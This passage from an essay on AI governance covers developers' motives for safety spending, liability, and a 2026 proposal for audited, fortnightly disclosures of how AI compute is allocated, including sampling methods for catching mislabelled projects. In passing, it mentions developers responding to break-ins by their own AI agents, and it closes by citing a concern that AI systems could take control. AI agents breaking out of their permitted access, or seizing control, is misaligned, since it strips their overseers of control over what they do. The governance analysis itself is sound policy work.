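In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive mostly attributes the company's safety spending to its mission, for which he says it has at many points given up revenue or much of its lead (Amodei 2026). But he also describes market pressure to invest in safety. When candidates accept a job at Anthropic, he asks them to tell the companies they rejected which of Anthropic's practices persuaded them, and he says those companies almost always become more interested in the practice. Customers sometimes have a similar effect. If this is right, competition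 for scarce researchers leads companies to do some safety work that no victim could have demanded in court.

Critics interpret the same behaviour less favourably. Thompson (2026), in *Anthropic's Safety Superpower*, argues that Anthropic's belief in its own commitment to safety lets it justify pursuing its business interests aggressively, and even challenging the American government. An analysis published by Fudan University notes that the company called for an industry-wide slowdown while it was rushing towards its share sale, and that observers have linked the two. The timing suggests a commercial motive, but a founder can believe in a danger and also profit from talking about it. More relevant to the liability debate, neither the company nor these critics put much weight on lawsuits.

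That silence is weak evidence that lawyers have little influence. A chief executive who reduced a risk because the lawyers insisted would be unlikely to say so in an essay about the company's mission, and the legal advice itself would normally be confidential.

Researchers can separate the motives by watching spending when one of them changes and the others don't. Economists could learn something from the Texas drillers because a new law took effect for similar companies on different dates. AI offers a few similar opportunities, such as the European Union's new product liability rules and New York's reporting law, which both take effect around the end of 2026. If developers published their safety spending every few weeks, researchers could check whether it rose around those dates.

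The result would still be hard to interpret because every large developer sells in both places, which leaves no unaffected group for comparison. Companies also prepare for new laws months ahead, and in late 2026 they were responding to investigations and to break-ins by their own agents. A sharp rise at one developer would therefore prove little, and it would be more informative to find no change at any of them, since that would suggest this much extra liability made no difference.

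### What better accounts would contain

In November 2026 the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published a plan for audited accounts of how AI developers use their computing power. *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* (Lifland 2026) argues for these accounts, and *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen 2026) sets out the details. The plan is meant to slow AI development by limiting the computing power used to make models more capable, but the accounts would also give outsiders their first regular view of safety spending.

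A developer would log every job its computers run, recording the chips used, the hours, the person responsible and the code or data involved. It would convert different chips into a common unit and sort the jobs into categories. About every two weeks it would publish the totals, its methods and the likely errors, and an independent auditor would check them. Dean and Larsen give an invented example of such a report and a second version showing the same company after it has slowed down.

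| Use of computing | Without a slowdown | With a slowdown |
|---|---|---|
| Serving customers | 19% | 51% |
| Customer use that also feeds training | 2% | 1% |
| Screening for misuse | 4% | 11% |
| Research that improves capabilities | 64% | 19% |
| Other research, including safety | 4% | 11% |
| Idle | 7% | 7% |

Before the slowdown, non-capability research takes 4 of the 68 points of computing that go to research, or about 6%. This matches Anthropic's disclosure, perhaps on purpose. After the slowdown, its share of research computing rises to 37%, although most of the computing freed from capability research goes to customers.

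The figures match, but they may rest on different definitions. Dean and Larsen count a job as capability research if it improves capabilities at all, even if it also makes models safer. Under that rule, some of Anthropic's 6% could count as capability research. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, defend counting too much as capability research rather than too little, because a company under pressure will relabel whatever it can. Counting everything an AI company does as capability research would be simplest, but a company that reached its limit on such research would then have to stop its safety work too.

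This strict definition can understate how much care a company takes, because it excludes work that makes models both safer and more useful, which may be the safety work companies do most willingly. Publishing two figures would help, one for work that only improves safety and one for all work with a serious safety purpose. If a company's broad figure were 30% and its narrow figure 4%, readers would learn that most of its safety spending goes to work that also helps sell its products.

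#### Checking the numbers

Lifland explains that auditors have to establish that the computers they can see are doing what the company says, and that the company has no others. A developer could rent chips elsewhere or use another company's model to do its research. It could also describe capability research as safety research.

To catch mislabelling, Dean and Larsen would have the company describe perhaps 30 of its non-capability projects, chosen at random but with larger projects more likely to be picked. If 10% of the computing attributed to non-capability projects were mislabelled, a sample of 30 would have a 96% chance of including at least one mislabelled project. If 2% were mislabelled, the chance would be 45%, but another sample would be taken two weeks later.

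By one estimate, auditors could keep the error to about 6% even if a company tried hard to deceive them. That is accurate enough to show whether capability research has fallen from 66% of all computing to 20%, as in one example. If the 6% is also a share of all computing, it is larger than the 4% that the example gives to safety and similar research. An audit designed to enforce a slowdown might then be unable to distinguish a company that had doubled its safety research from one that had abandoned it.

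Outside reviewers also need the right to publish what they find. METR, which tests AI models, had unusual access to Anthropic's internal evidence for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), and could freely give its main conclusions about risk. But Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. Broad percentages would reveal less than research results do, although rivals might learn from a fortnightly series when a big training run had begun.

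#### Liability for false figures

Dean and Larsen want companies to publish these reports under penalty for false statements. Companies would start by including the figures in the safety frameworks that California's SB 53 already requires, and later report them in financial reports or under a regulation with stronger penalties. SB 53's penalties are too small to matter to a frontier developer. Investors who bought shares relying on false figures could claim far more, and unlike the victims of an epidemic, they could easily show whom to sue. Dean and Larsen expect that chief executives and boards would then check the numbers carefully to protect themselves.

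Liability for dishonest reporting seems more promising than it first appears, because a court can decide whether a company reported its computing honestly even if it can't say how much care a frontier model needs. OpenAI's 20% computing pledge might have gone differently if the company had been required to report its progress every two weeks.

Even if developers honestly reported how much computing they use for safety, the reports would leave out safety salaries, delayed releases and what the spending achieved. A developer could add the first two fairly easily by reporting the number of safety staff and listing each delay with its length and the reason for it. A court or an insurer would most want to know what the spending achieved. To show that, the developer would need to publish estimates of how much each major precaution had reduced the risk, along with the tests behind them.

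Larsen and Dean (2026), who proposed the plan, don't think any of these shares would be enough. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, the version on their group's blog, they estimate that limiting capability research to 15% of computing from January 2027 would delay an explosive acceleration of AI progress by about a year. They think a year is probably too short to prevent AI systems from taking control, and would use it to negotiate stronger rules.
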